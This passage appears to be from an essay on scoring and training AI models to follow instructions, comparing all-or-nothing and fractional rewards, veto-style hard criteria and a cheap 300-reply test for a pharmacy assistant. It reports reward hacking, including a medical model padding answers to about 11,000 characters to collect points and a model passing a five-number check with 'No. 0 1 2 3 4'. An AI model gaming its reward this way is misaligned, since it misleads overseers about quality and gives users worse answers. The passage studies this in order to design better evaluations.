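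The exact weights may matter less than expected in some settings. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to behave safely, compared fixed weights with weights that a judge chose for each task. Safety scores under the two methods differed by 0.1 to 3.0 points across its three models. This is reassuring about small changes in weights, but it isn't evidence that trading one kind of harm against another is acceptable.

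Single-norm tests are unrealistic because real assistants have long lists of instructions, and the International Network's guidance says that tests should reflect the conditions of use as far as practical. Model H would have been approved on a single-norm test alone. These are good reasons to test models with many instructions as well, but the single-norm test is still worth keeping, because Model H's pass on it shows that the model's problem is the combination of instructions.

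*Publishing the rules encourages developers to game them.* I think this is the most serious of the four for any rule that adds up points, because developers can look for the points that are easiest to earn. If each hard norm has its own limit, extra marks for format can't make up for a disclosure. The pharmacy still has to keep some of its requests secret and check that replies are useful, so that a model can't pass by refusing every question.

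### When the score becomes a training target

Developers can also train models directly on these scores. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several replies, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. The reward for following instructions can be all-or-nothing, like a strict score, or fractional, like the share of constraints the reply meets.

Published comparisons of all-or-nothing and fractional rewards disagree. He and colleagues got the higher average on AdvancedIF with the all-or-nothing reward, though the fractional reward did better on multi-turn requests. On single-turn requests with many instructions, training with the fractional reward lowered the model's strict score from 60.7% to 49.8%, while training with the all-or-nothing reward raised it to 66.4%. They also tried a half-and-half mixture of the two rewards and report an average of 55.7%, but its three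 category scores average 52.8%. If the category scores are right, the mixture did worse than either reward alone.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Failures as Successes*, trained three smaller models with both kinds of reward and tested them on seven benchmarks. The fractional reward gave the higher strict score in 17 of the 21 comparisons, and its average advantage across all 21 was 0.7 points. So a developer who cares only about the strict score still can't assume that the strict score is the best reward to train with.

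Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, offer a partial explanation. In the simplest version of their theory, training changes a reply's underlying score at a rate of

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-V\big),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the current probability of reply $y$, $r(y)$ is its reward and $V$ is the average reward. Training favours replies that are better than average, but it favours common ones more strongly than rare ones.

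Suppose a model satisfies exactly one of two constraints in 50% of its replies, both in 1%, and neither in the rest. Treat each of these three kinds of reply as a single reply. If each satisfied constraint earns a reward of 0.5, the average reward is 0.26. The push towards replies that satisfy one constraint is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.26) = 0.12, while the push towards replies that satisfy both is 0.01 × (1 − 0.26) = 0.0074, about 16 times weaker. The model may therefore get stuck satisfying only the easier constraint. With an all-or-nothing reward, the average is 0.01, and only replies that satisfy both constraints get a positive push.

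Shang and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model on pairs of constraints. If one constraint was much easier at the start, fractional rewards could lead the model to learn only that one. If the two were about equally hard, fractional and all-or-nothing rewards both tended to work. In another case, a model learned both constraints with fractional rewards but failed with all-or-nothing ones.

With an all-or-nothing reward, a model that never satisfies every constraint always gets zero and has nothing to learn from. This may be why *Light-IF* (2025) found that a reward with more levels trained a small model faster and more steadily. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by removing the broken constraints from the request after a failed attempt, so that the reply becomes a correct answer to an easier request. Their method did better than both ordinary rewards in all 21 comparisons.

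### Buying back a missed decision

A result from medical advice is more worrying for hard norms. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with a weighted sum of separate criteria. The model's score on criteria like those it trained on rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on other criteria, which doctors had written to check whether an answer was appropriate, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

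The trained model responded to "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case. One criterion was that the referral not be buried in a long text. The model had learned to collect easy points by mentioning as many things as possible.

The researchers then grouped the same criteria, without changing their wording, and gave credit for a group only if all its criteria held. The score for appropriate answers was 34.9 instead of 26.0. Rewriting the groups and adding conditions that would cancel a group's credit, such as delaying urgent care, raised it to 36.8. Neither changing the weights of the separate criteria nor making the answers shorter helped.

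This supports grouping linked criteria, but it doesn't clearly favor all-or-nothing scoring. Partial credit within the rewritten groups gave 36.3, and a single overall mark for the whole original list gave 36.7, both about as good. The harm seems to come from scoring every criterion separately and adding up the results. All of these versions scored well below the untrained model's 54.1, although they covered more of the criteria used in training.

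Other training methods separate essential criteria from the rest, much as the proposal does for reporting. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the ordinary reward by the verdicts on its hard criteria, which it uses to stop models from exploiting the reward:

$$r_{\text{veto}}=r\prod_{h}v_h.$$

Failing a single hard criterion $h$ makes $v_h$ zero and cancels the whole reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives no reward if a reply fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, and otherwise gives a weighted sum. In *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025), using the criteria to reject whole batches of answers worked better on two datasets than adding them to the reward.

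Which criteria an all-or-nothing score includes also matters. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes training with an all-or-nothing reward that covers only what a reply must do. The model's strict score on AdvancedIF rose from 45.5% to 62.9%, and its final replies became shorter. When the developers added optional criteria, bringing the total to about ten per request, the replies became long and repetitive.

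Combining the checks differently can't help if none of them measures the reply's quality. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* gives the example of a model that had to include exactly five numbers in its explanation. It replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and passed every check. Across five training set-ups, rewarding constraints alone raised the average constraint score from 27.0% to 44.9% but lowered the average quality rating from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. Adding a bonus for replies that had a high probability under the original model, given the request without its constraints, kept quality at 4.6 but raised the constraint score only to 34.6%.

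### A version for a small team

A team with little money can start with the one norm whose violation would do the most harm. It should write 300 different requests that tempt the assistant to break that norm, give the assistant the same instructions it will have in service, and collect one reply to each request. At 80 words per reply, the team would have 24,000 words to read, which takes about two hours, so it can check every reply itself without a judge.

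It should then publish the number of violations, the upper bound and a spreadsheet of the verdicts. Word counts and other format checks can go in the same spreadsheet if a program can run them. The single-norm test can wait until there are violations to explain.

A test of 300 replies would be enough to reject Model H, which would reveal a medicine in about 15 of them. It would be too small to approve Model G under a limit of 0.5%, because even with no violations, the upper bound on the violation rate would be 1%. The team could still deploy Model G with a pharmacist reading each reply about someone else's prescription before it is sent, and record the pharmacist's verdicts as the start of a larger test.
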